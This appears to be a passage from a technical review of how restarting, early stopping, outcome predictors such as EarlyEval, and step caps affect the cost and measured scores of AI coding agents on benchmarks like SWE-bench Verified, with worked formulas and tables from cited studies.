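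Most tasks have a success rate s near 0 or 1, so the average of s(1 − s) over a benchmark is small. Qwen3-Coder has a 48% success rate and a correlation of 0.80 between runs of the same task, so its average is 0.48 × 0.52 × (1 − 0.80), or about 5 percentage points. Even a perfect monitor with one free restart per failing run would only raise this agent's success rate from 48% to about 53%.

Stopping a run without restarting it can't raise the success rate, but it can reduce the tokens used per success. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, FailFast at its 5% false-positive target cut the tokens Qwen3.6-27B used per solved task by about 16%, even after accounting for the stopped runs that would have succeeded.

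### Restarting on a timer

Computer scientists studied restarts long before language models existed. Some randomised search algorithms usually finish quickly but occasionally get stuck for a very long time, so it helps to stop and start again. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed a schedule of attempts with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any chosen unit. Its expected running time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible schedule's, and using it doesn't require knowing how long the algorithm tends to take.

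This guarantee assumes that the algorithm can keep trying until it succeeds, but an agent with a fixed budget can't. If the chosen unit leaves no attempt in the schedule long enough to finish the task, the agent's success rate is zero.

Jain and Vedam show that a poorly matched restart schedule can solve far fewer tasks than uninterrupted runs. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each made five attempts at seven SymPy tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with at most 30 model calls per attempt. They ran the hidden tests after every action to find when each attempt first succeeded. Luna's successes came between calls 4 and 16, and DeepSeek's between calls 11 and 30. Luby restart schedules with the same 30-call limit would have solved 46–67% of tasks for Luna, compared with 83% for uninterrupted runs. For DeepSeek, they would have solved none, compared with 69%.

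Restarting once after call 16 raised Luna's estimated success rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek's by 42.3. Luna's whole gain came from one failed attempt at a task that a fresh run would have solved four times out of five (1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 2.3%). The gain did not appear on 12 further tasks. On seven of these, every attempt succeeded before the restart point. On the other five, the only success came at call 23, so a restart would have ended that attempt before it succeeded.

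The researchers also checked whether their data showed that restarting or continuing was better on any individual task. They compared the two options at six points in the runs, using confidence intervals wide enough to hold for all 156 comparisons at once. At least one run was still going in 103 of these comparisons, and none of the 103 showed a reliable difference.

With five attempts per task, no other result was possible. Under the audit's method, five successes out of five give a lower limit of 15% on the success rate, and no successes out of five give an upper limit of 85%, so the ranges overlap even when the results are completely opposite. Separating them would take at least 14 runs on each side. The audit is therefore good evidence that decisions about individual tasks need a lot of data, but not that restarts don't work.

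### Replays under a shared token limit

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts on far more data, the 147,002 coding runs described in the previous section. Their monitor scored each run after 20,000 tokens, using counts from the bug report and the agent's actions so far, and restarted the lower-scoring half. The original run and its replacement shared a limit of 75,000 tokens. They estimated the result by substituting other recorded runs of the same task, which counted as successes only if they finished within the remaining 55,000 tokens. As a control, they restarted the same number of runs at random. The last column below is calculated from the published differences.

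| Model and scaffold | Continue | Restart the lower-scoring half | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5, SWE-agent | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5, OpenHands | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The restart formula shows why continuing works better than restarting here. This monitor could barely distinguish good from bad runs of the same task, so on each task it flagged about the same share f of both. With TPR and FPR both equal to f, the gain from restarting is f(r − s). The replacement has 20,000 fewer tokens than the original run, so r is usually lower than s, and restarting lowers the success rate on average.

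The monitor still beat random restarts in both Qwen3.5 settings, by up to 2.0 points, but this does not by itself show that it recognised bad runs. Srinivasan and colleagues split the difference exactly between the effect of which tasks the monitor interrupted and the effect of which runs it chose within a task. In SWE-agent, the choice of tasks contributed 1.75 points and the choice of runs 0.24. Across the four settings, the choice of runs contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

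The monitor did better than chance there because it interrupted more runs on hard tasks, where fewer runs would have succeeded anyway. But the runs that replace them also fail more often on hard tasks. With Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax, this second effect was larger, and the monitor did worse than random restarts.

The researchers repeated the comparison with four token limits, seven thresholds and both kinds of restart, for a total of 224 configurations across the four settings. Continuing was better in 216 of them when success rate and token use were considered together. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting gained 0.003 points but used 376 more tokens per run.

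In half of these configurations, restarting had little chance of succeeding: the limit was 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, and 91–100% of runs needed more tokens than a replacement would have had left. At 75,000 and 100,000 tokens, where restarting was more feasible, continuing still did better in 111 of 112 configurations. The result covers restarts from scratch after 20,000 tokens, with a monitor that had almost no information about the individual run. When Shen and colleagues chose restart points by resuming runs many times, real restarts did better than continuing.

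### Choosing tasks instead of stopping runs

A monitor that detects only task difficulty can still help decide how to allocate tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks each policy solved. A round-robin policy attempted the unsolved tasks in turn. Another policy ranked tasks by a different model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens per run, and attempted the highest-ranked tasks first.

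With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks under round-robin and 167 under the ranking. A policy given the agent's true success rates solved 173. The other model's success rates were useful because their per-task correlation with Qwen3.6-35B's was 0.86. Part of the ranking's advantage came from using the number of tokens each task would take, which was taken from the agent's own recorded runs and would not be known for a new task.

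Stopping runs was much less useful. In a test on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the rebuilt Automata monitor aborted runs after five turns. Aborting alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than an allocation policy that updated its estimates after each attempt, and no more than round-robin. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, which is consistent with no effect.

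In simulations of better monitors, aborting at turn five helped only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's errors fell mostly on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 or more. Real monitors scored 0.50–0.55 this early. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

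Small budgets probably raise these thresholds because a good allocation policy spends them on easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to abort. The thresholds may be lower for a monitor that waits until later in the run, as FailFast does. They apply when the goal is to solve as many tasks as possible, but an evaluator measuring an agent's success rate on a whole benchmark can't skip the hard tasks.

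### Offering the old edits to the new run

Wang and colleagues found a restart that works better. Their system, RestartSmart, lets the agent continue after a FailFast alarm until it has made an edit and then taken five steps without another. It then saves the changes to the code and starts a new run of the same model with a clean copy of the code and none of the old conversation. The new run gets a tool for viewing, applying or removing the old edits, along with a warning that they may be wrong and an instruction to reproduce the bug before trying them.

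The researchers compared this with restarting from scratch after the same alarms. At the 25% false-positive target, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when it was offered the old edits, but only to 66.8% when it restarted from scratch. The table shows the published rates as counts.

| Out of 100 runs | From scratch | Old edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
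| Of these, solved after the restart | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs stopped | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Of these, failed after the restart | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Change in solved tasks | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Extra tokens, compared with single runs | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Of the 38.8 stopped runs, 41% would have succeeded, so the replacements had to succeed more often than that for restarting to help. Replacements that started from scratch succeeded 42% of the time, about break-even, while those that started with the old edits succeeded 55% of the time.

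Three of the five points between the two methods came from repairing false alarms, and the other two from rescuing more failing runs. A run that was going to succeed has often written a useful edit by the time of the alarm, or is about to. Restarting from scratch loses that edit and may fail, whereas a new run that receives the edit can check it and keep it. When edits were saved at the moment of the alarm, 18.8% of the falsely stopped runs failed after the restart, compared with 8.8% when the agent was allowed to finish the edits first. Keeping the work makes false alarms much less damaging, so the monitor can be allowed to raise more of them.

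Each new run gets a full 100 steps, while in the replays by Srinivasan and colleagues a new run had only the steps that were left. The gain also took 43.8% more tokens, which might have produced a similar gain if used differently, such as for second attempts at selected tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test this. At the 10% target, the gain was 3.2 points with 30.3% more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B gained 3 to 4 points, but their advantage over restarting from scratch was small enough to be chance.

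Jain and Vedam tried a different kind of restart on four very hard SymPy tasks, and it didn't help. When Luna repeatedly produced invalid tool calls, they cleared the conversation but kept all its edits. Luna succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. Forcing Luna to start from its old edits may have hurt, but it had little chance of solving these tasks either way.

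### Interrupting a run without ending it

Some systems respond to an alarm by correcting the agent and letting the run continue. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple corrections. One undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other added a warning that failure was likely. The critic, a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 and could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The table shows the range over both corrections, each with raw and recalibrated probabilities. HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

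| Benchmark and agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |

If an agent succeeds on a share s of runs without corrections, and corrections rescue a share a of its failures and derail a share d of its successes, its success rate changes by (1 − s)a − sd. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 10.7% of the time without corrections. Corrections rescued about 12% of its failures and derailed about 56% of its successes, for a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. At these rates, corrections help only an agent that would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time.

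Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before using any intervention. This is sensible, but 50 tasks at that success rate produce only about five successes per pass, so the estimate of d is rough. Some of the apparent rescues and derailments are also chance differences between two runs of the same task. These differences affect a and d, but on average they cancel out in the gain.

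The critic's 0.94 is pooled across 21 held-out tasks, so it may largely reflect how hard each task was. The researchers estimate that even a perfect critic would gain only 4 to 8 points, so better prediction would not have helped much. The critic hurt MiniMax partly by interrupting it so often. Recalibrating the probabilities cut interventions by 71% for GLM but by only 3% for MiniMax. MiniMax also recovered from only 12% of interventions, compared with 25% for GLM.

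Wang and colleagues tested the process reward model from *When Agents go Astray*, running it with Claude Sonnet 4 to advise two much weaker models. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose by 4.2 points and Qwen3.6-27B's fell by 3.2, but neither change was statistically clear.

### Stopping because the work looks finished

A run can also be worth stopping because it has probably succeeded. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a short summary of a similar bug it fixed before. After each edit or test, the agent rates its confidence that the current patch is sufficient, and it stops if the rating is above 90 out of 100. When an agent writes several patches for each task and then chooses one, *EET* stops requesting patches after a rating above 90 or below 40, and the agent chooses from those it has.

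Mistakes do less harm here than when a monitor abandons a run, because the patch is kept. Stopping loses only the chance that the agent would later have fixed a wrong patch, which was usually low in the replays by Yang and colleagues. It also removes the small risk that the agent will break a correct one.

Across three agents and two models, EET cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified by 19–55% and never lowered the share of tasks solved by more than 0.2 points. On Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini, it cut costs by 28% compared with the plain agent, without changing the share solved. With the summaries but no early stopping, costs rose by 3% and the share solved rose by 0.4 points. With early stopping but no summaries, costs fell by 59%, but the share solved fell by 10.4 points. The agent's confidence was evidently a poor reason to stop unless the agent had a similar solved bug to compare with.

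It is less clear how often the system stops early. Guo and colleagues report early stops on 9–14% of tasks, but Agentless, which normally writes four patches per task, averaged between 1.9 and 2.7 with EET. If only 14% of tasks had stopped early, the average could not have fallen below about 3.6 patches.

Stopping on low confidence can save more than stopping on high confidence when an agent fails often. Trae Agent solved 28% of 100 tuning tasks. Stopping only below the lower confidence threshold cut the cost from $34.80 to $28.20, while stopping only above the upper threshold cut it to $31.20. Neither lost any solved tasks, but raising the lower threshold from 40 to 50 lost four.

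The ratings rank patches well, but they aren't reliable probabilities. Patches rated above 90 passed the hidden tests 93% of the time for Trae Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 64% for Agentless with GPT-5-mini. An evaluator who stops a run because of such a rating still has to test the patch to know whether it works.

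## Benchmark scores with predicted outcomes in place of finished runs

An evaluator who only needs an agent's score can stop a run early and record a prediction as its result, without testing the agent's work. Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval does this. On SWE-bench Verified, it cuts the number of steps by about a quarter and shifts an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. But the error varies between agents and can be larger than the difference an evaluator is trying to measure. Nobody seems to have tested the method systematically on agents stronger than the ones it learned from.

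### From a partial run to a recorded result

Shi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 45-step OpenHands run on a bug in a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. By step 20, the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it changed one line of the source code, and it spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An observer who knew the human-written fix could have recorded a success at step 23, at roughly half the cost of the full run.

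EarlyEval learns to recognise such moments from other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark.

1. It cuts each training run of T steps after every step, including step 0, and labels all T + 1 partial runs with the run's final result. Each partial run has a weight of 1/(T + 1), so long runs don't dominate the training.
2. It describes each partial run with 517 numbers. Of these, 115 cover the agent's behaviour, such as how often it has repeated an action or when it first edited a file. Another 320 summarise the text of the task, the actions and the replies. The last 82 describe the human repair and its overlap with the files, functions and tests the agent has touched.
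3. Two sets of boosted decision trees learn from these numbers. One predicts success and the other predicts failure.
4. A logistic curve with two adjustable parameters, fitted on runs kept out of the training, converts each raw score into a probability. This is called Platt scaling, and it leaves the ranking of runs unchanged.
5. After every step of a new run, EarlyEval compares the two probabilities with two thresholds. If the probability of success or of failure reaches its threshold, the run stops and the prediction becomes its result. Otherwise the run continues to its end and the benchmark's own tests decide.

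The two classifiers use the same numbers and opposite labels, so they should behave much like a single classifier with two cut-offs. In the experiments, they almost never both reached their thresholds in the same run.

An evaluator can compare a run with the human repair, which a monitor in everyday use can't, but the comparison adds little to the saving in steps. EarlyEval saved 26.0% of steps on SWE-bench Verified with the 82 numbers about the repair and 24.7% without them. Removing the behavioural numbers cut the saving to 16.4%.

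### Savings, accuracy and rankings

The experiments use more than 21,000 recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench (89 command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (108 tasks that require many different tools). Shi and colleagues held out one agent at a time, trained the classifiers on the other agents' runs and tested them on the held-out agent's runs. They did this twice for TerminalBench, because its agents combine a few models with several scaffolds. In one test they removed all training runs that used the held-out agent's model, and in the other they removed all training runs that used its scaffold.

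| Benchmark | Agents | Threshold | Steps saved | Correct among stopped runs | Average change in score | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 0.95 | 26.0% | 95.0% | +0.8 | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, model not in training | 37 | 0.90 | 24.6% | 89.4% | −2.0 | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, scaffold not in training | 37 | 0.85 | 12.7% | 91.8% | −0.9 | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 22 | 0.90 | 23.0% | 96.6% | −0.9 | 0.994 |

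Spearman's ρ compares the ranking of agents from early-stopped runs with the ranking from full runs, and a value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The savings in input tokens, 33% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on Toolathlon, are larger than the savings in steps.

Only the SWE-bench Verified row uses both classifiers. The researchers ranked agents on Toolathlon and TerminalBench with the failure classifier alone, because the success classifier never reached the 0.90 threshold on Toolathlon and was right only 69% of the time on TerminalBench with unseen scaffolds. They chose each threshold after seeing its results, taking the lowest one that kept the average size of the error to about two points. An evaluator with a new agent would have to choose a threshold without those results.

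The probabilities are not always accurate when a run stops. On SWE-bench Verified, success predictions at the 0.97 threshold were right 93.5% of the time, slightly less often than at the 0.95 threshold. On TerminalBench with a new scaffold, success predictions at the 0.75 threshold were right only 61% of the time.

### How wrong predictions change a score

A run recorded as a success that would have failed adds one success to the agent's total, and a run recorded as a failure that would have succeeded removes one. Correct predictions and finished runs change nothing. If coverage is the share of all runs stopped with a given label, and precision the share of those labels that are correct, then

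score error = success coverage × (1 − success precision) − failure coverage × (1 − failure precision)

On SWE-bench Verified at the 0.95 threshold, the change in score is 20.4% × 6.1% − 14.4% × 3.3%, or about +0.8 points, which matches the reported average. On Toolathlon, EarlyEval uses only the failure classifier, which can never raise a score, and the change is −27.6% × 3.4%, or about −0.9 points.

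The next table shows results for SWE-bench Verified at successively lower thresholds. The columns for wrong results and average error are calculated from the published precision and coverage. The last column averages the absolute errors across agents.

| Threshold | Runs stopped | Input tokens saved | Runs given a wrong result | Average error, points | Average size of error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
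| 0.97 | 20% | 22% | 0.8% | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 35% | 33% | 1.7% | +0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 56% | 55% | 4.1% | +1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.85 | 66% | 68% | 6.1% | +1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 82% | 9.5% | +2.2 | 4.1 |

Accuracy among stopped runs is a poor guide to the error in the score, because it doesn't reflect how many runs were stopped or whether the mistakes cancel out. Shi and colleagues compared EarlyEval with a small language model trained to make the same predictions. EarlyEval predicted 95.0% of its stopped runs correctly, and the language model 90.7%. But the language model stopped only about half as many runs, so each method gave a wrong result to 1.7% of all runs. The language model's scores were slightly closer to the true scores, with an average error of 0.8 points, so its mistakes must have cancelled out more.

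An alternative is to skip some tasks at random and run the rest to the end. If an evaluator skips a share f of 500 tasks, the score's error averages at most about 1.8 × √(f / (1 − f)) points. Skipping 33% of the tasks gives an average error of up to 1.2 points, and skipping 82% gives up to 3.7. EarlyEval's errors for the same savings in input tokens are 1.1 and 4.1, so on SWE-bench Verified it does slightly better than random skipping at strict thresholds and slightly worse at loose ones. It is more useful on a small benchmark such as Toolathlon, where randomly skipping 44% of the 108 tasks could shift a score by up to 3.4 points on average.

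Evaluators can also choose the tasks more carefully. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, selected tasks using a statistical model of task difficulty trained on other agents' runs. They ran only 10% of the tasks to the end and estimated full scores on four versions of SWE-bench with an average error of 4.1 points. EarlyEval has the same error at the 0.75 threshold, where it uses 18% of the input tokens.

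### A small average and a large difference

The TerminalBench scores of three agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 did not all shift by the same amount, so average errors of one or two points can do more harm than they would if the shift were uniform.

| Scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Change in score, model not in training | Change in score, scaffold not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
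| Claude Code | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| OpenHands | −4.6 | −1.4 |
| Average of all 37 agents | −2.0 | −0.9 |

In the first test, EarlyEval's errors would shift a comparison between Claude Code and OpenHands by 3.4 points in favour of Claude Code. Out of about 180 runs per agent, it wrongly stopped roughly two Claude Code runs and eight OpenHands runs that would have succeeded. In the second test, the errors favour OpenHands by 1.4 points. Adding a fixed correction to OpenHands' score wouldn't work, because the direction of the error depends on the training runs and the threshold.

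On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval's errors also appear to depend on which agent is being tested. At the 0.75 threshold, the average error is +2.2 points but the average absolute error is 4.1, so EarlyEval must overrate some agents and underrate others. If the wrong predictions occurred at random, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The average absolute error implies a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, assuming a normal distribution. At the 0.95 threshold, the same calculation gives about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. At that threshold, the measured difference between two agents would typically be off by about 1.6 points.

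Some of this variation depends on how good the agent is. Let a be its true success rate, u the share of its failures recorded as successes, and v the share of its successes recorded as failures. Then

recorded score = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)u = u + (1 − u − v)a

Even if u and v are the same for every agent, weak agents' scores rise, strong agents' scores fall, and the gaps between agents shrink to 1 − u − v of their original size. If EarlyEval predicts only failures, u is zero and each agent's score falls by v × a, so the best agents lose the most points.

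The published results fit this pattern. Shi and colleagues list the score changes for the top three agents in each of their four tests, and 10 of these 12 changes are lower than the average for all agents in the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro lost 1.4 points, GPT-5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.2. The average change across all 16 agents was +0.8, so the other 13 gained about 1.1 points on average.

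### Why the rankings look so stable

For n agents without ties, Spearman's ρ is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose an evaluation ranks 37 agents with the first and second swapped, the third and fourth swapped, and so on, so that only the last is in the correct place. The other 36 agents are each off by one place, and 18 comparisons between neighbours are wrong. Spearman's ρ is still 1 − 216/50,616 = 0.996, higher than any correlation reported for EarlyEval.

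*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) explains that Kendall's τ has a more direct meaning, since (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of agents is in the right order. In the example, 648 of 666 pairs (97%) are in the right order. Even this figure is a poor guide to how well close competitors are ranked, because two agents chosen at random from a wide field usually have very different scores. Pooled AUROC has a similar weakness, since it mostly compares runs of different tasks.

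On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 16 agents kept their rank. On TerminalBench, with the model held out of training, 15 of 37 agents changed rank. Assuming no ties, a ρ of 0.959 means those 15 moved by a root mean square of nearly five places. EarlyEval can reliably separate a strong agent from a weak one, but someone choosing between two neighbours on a leaderboard needs to know the error in that comparison.

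Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for published scores and EarlyEval for development, where a team evaluates many versions of one agent. EarlyEval's errors may well be similar for two versions of the same agent and mostly cancel when the versions are compared. The experiments don't test this, because every agent in them has a different model or scaffold. Many changes to a prompt or scaffold improve an agent by only a point or two, so even a small remaining error could hide the effect.

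### Agents stronger than the training agents

Evaluators often want to score a new model that is stronger than all earlier ones. Holding out one agent at a time seldom tests this, because the training data usually includes other agents of about the same strength. When Gemini 3 Pro was held out, for example, the training runs still included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published experiment seems to have trained classifiers like EarlyEval's on older agents and used them to score newer agents' stopped runs, so any conclusion about stronger new agents is an inference from related evidence.

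The main risk is that a prediction may depend on how earlier agents did on the task. Shi and colleagues held out agents but apparently not tasks, so the classifiers could learn which tasks the other agents had failed. Removing the task description from the inputs made almost no difference, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the file names and commands in a run can also identify the task. Task features help predict the outcome even without earlier agents' results on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken a step, on tasks that EarlyEval had not trained on.

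Suppose earlier agents have never solved 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and the classifiers stop runs on 15 of these because they predict failure. For the earlier agents, all 15 predictions are correct. If a new agent can solve half of the 20 tasks, seven or eight of the predictions will be wrong, and its score will be about 7.5 points too low. All the missing points would be for tasks that earlier agents had never solved.

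A smaller loss of accuracy would also lower scores. On SWE-bench Verified at the 0.95 threshold, wrong failure predictions lower an agent's score by 0.5 points on average. If the precision of failure predictions fell from 96.7% to 80% for a new agent and coverage stayed the same, the wrong ones would lower its score by 2.9 points.

The TerminalBench test that left the held-out agent's model out of the training data comes closest to this situation. The top three agents all used Claude Opus 4.5, and their classifiers had trained only on runs by other models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three agents lost 3.1 points on average, while the other 34 lost about 1.9. This is only weak evidence that classifiers do worse on new models, because strong agents have more successes that can be misclassified as failures, even when the classifier is equally accurate for every agent.

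Other predictors also lose accuracy on models they weren't trained on. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a failure predictor's AUROC fell by 0.05–0.15 when it was applied to a different model on the same customer-service tasks, but stayed well above chance. Pham and colleagues expect AgentStop to need retraining for each new model, because the token probabilities it uses can differ so much between models.

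### Evidence from smaller sets of questions

A related shortcut is to run a new model on only some of a benchmark's questions and predict its full score with a formula trained on earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 questions per new model. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, fitting a regression to a random sample of questions cut the error by 37% compared with averaging the sample. But most methods failed to beat that average when the new models were better than all the earlier ones.

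*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) measured how large the errors become when using 10% of the questions and 30 earlier models. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in points.

| Method | Similar models in training | New model family | Only weaker models in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected questions | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
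| Average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

In the last column, the training models came from the bottom half of the leaderboard and the new models from the top 30%. The regression's error rose sixfold, and its Spearman correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65. Holding out a whole model family hardly affected the regression's accuracy. A method can therefore pass a test much like the one Shi and colleagues used and still fail badly on stronger models.

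The correction in the last row also uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model would do on the unanswered questions, but it uses the new model's actual answers to estimate how far off those predictions are. This is probably why it stays much more accurate when the earlier models' results predict the new model's poorly.

A less extreme test on agents gave better results. Ndzomga ordered the agents on eight benchmarks by submission date and predicted each agent's score from a subset of tasks, training only on agents submitted earlier. The best methods' Spearman correlation was 0.90, down from 0.95 when one agent was held out at a time. Their R² fell more, from 0.90 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect prediction of the scores and 0 means no better than predicting the average score for every agent. Each new agent joined the training set for the next prediction, so the agent being predicted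 was usually not much different from those already in the set. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks unsuitable.

The age of the training data may affect how well a new model's scores can be predicted more than the model's strength does. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores, found smaller errors for new models when the training data included recent releases. It also found that higher-scoring models were easier to predict.

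When EarlyEval has low confidence in its prediction for an unfamiliar agent, the run continues and gets its true result, a protection that subsets of questions lack. This seems to have happened with new scaffolds on TerminalBench. At the 0.90 threshold, the failure classifier stopped 19.3% of runs with 89.4% precision when only the model was missing from its training data, and 5.1% of runs with 93.3% precision when the scaffold was missing. If so, fewer of an unfamiliar agent's runs would be stopped early, and its score would stay mostly intact. The protection is lost when the classifier's confidence is high, as it may be on a task that every earlier agent has failed.

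The evidence as a whole suggests that EarlyEval would underrate an agent much stronger than its training agents, mainly by wrongly predicting that its runs would fail, but it doesn't show by how much. Researchers could do a first test without new runs by sorting the 16 models in Shi and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified data by release date, training the classifiers on the older half and scoring the newer half. An evaluator who has a new agent can check the error directly by letting a random sample of its stopped runs finish.

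## Step caps and milestone estimates

An evaluator can also avoid long runs without training a predictor. One way is to cap every run at a fixed number of steps, tokens or minutes. Another is to split a task into stages, measure how often the agent passes each stage from a prepared starting point, and multiply the success rates. Both methods usually make an agent look weaker than it is. A cap can also reverse the ranking of two agents, and the multiplied success rate can be far too low if the agent can retry a stage without losing its earlier progress.

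### What a capped score measures

Let F(t) be the share of runs solved by step t. The plot of F(t) against t is the agent's completion curve, and a benchmark that stops every run at step c reports F(c). The cap lowers the score only if the curve is still rising at c, in which case the score is a lower limit on what the agent can do.

A run can count as solved once the agent has submitted a correct result, or as soon as its work would pass the tests. Runs count as solved earlier under the second definition because agents keep working after their first correct patch. Cim and colleagues report these figures for two agents on SWE-bench Verified, with medians over successful runs.

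| | Qwen3-Coder | Laguna-XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget | 100 | 250 |
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 56.0% |
| First correct patch (median step) | 30 | 38 |
| Agent stops (median step) | 48 | 95 |

If both agents had to submit within 100 steps, Qwen3-Coder would keep its 43.8%, since it already had that limit. Half of Laguna-XS.2's successful runs had ended by step 95, for a score of 28% at that point, so its score at step 100 would be about 30%. Laguna-XS.2 would go from leading by 12 points to trailing by about 14.

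The result would probably be different if the evaluator tested whatever code existed at the cap. Under that rule, Laguna-XS.2 reaches 28% at about step 38, 57 steps sooner. To stay ahead at step 100, it needs a correct patch by then in 78% of its eventual successes, which seems likely given the median of 38. The test could still run while a patch is temporarily broken. The rule also works only where the agent's work can be tested at any moment, so it wouldn't suit research tasks, where an agent halfway through a question has no answer to grade.

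### Telling the agent about the cap

This calculation assumes that Laguna-XS.2 would have worked the same way with 100 steps as with 250. METR (2026), a research group that measures what agents can do, points out that a curve measured over one long run matches separate runs with different budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects later in the run. A person with a day to finish a job works differently from one with a week. METR considered the size of this effect unclear, but in one experiment it was very large.

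In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) ran three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with no limit on turns (a turn is one step). They then repeated the runs with caps based on how many turns each model had used, and reminded the agent after every action how many turns it had left. For comparison, they re-scored the unlimited runs, counting every run that went past the cap as a failure.

| Model and cap | No cap | Unlimited runs, re-scored at the cap | Agent told of the cap |
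|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 44 turns | 75% | 24% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 64 turns | 75% | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 turns | 63% | 20% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 turns | 63% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT 4.1, 39 turns | 62% | 24% | 49% |
| GPT 4.1, 66 turns | 62% | 54% | 57% |

Re-scoring with a 44-turn cap changes Claude's 12-point lead over Gemini to a 30-point deficit. When the agents knew about the cap, Gemini led by only 5 points, which could be chance with 100 tasks. Claude had evidently been using turns it didn't need. But an agent can save only so many turns, and with a 19-turn cap Gemini produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks.

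The reminders may not explain the whole difference. An agent that produced no patch could have up to three attempts at a task, so some of the capped successes may have come on the second or third attempt. The models are also old, and newer ones may respond to a deadline differently.

Gao and Peng also tried a smaller cap with a single extension for agents that ran out of turns. This cost 6–24% less than allowing the same total number of turns from the start, and agents solved between one fewer and three more tasks out of 100.

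### Runs that hit the cap

An evaluator has to decide what to do with the runs that were still going at the cap. Let N be the number of runs, U the number still unfinished, and S the number that finished successfully. If a share q of the unfinished runs would have succeeded, then

true success rate = (S + qU) / N

Counting unfinished runs as failures assumes q is zero. Dropping them gives S / (N − U), which assumes they would have succeeded as often as finished runs. Gao and Peng's unlimited runs show how wrong both assumptions can be. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

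| Model and cap | True rate | Unfinished runs count as failures | Unfinished runs dropped | Unfinished runs that went on to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 44 turns | 75% | 24% | 89% | 51 of 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 64 turns | 75% | 63% | 84% | 12 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 turns | 63% | 54% | 72% | 9 of 25 |
| GPT 4.1, 66 turns | 62% | 54% | 71% | 8 of 24 |

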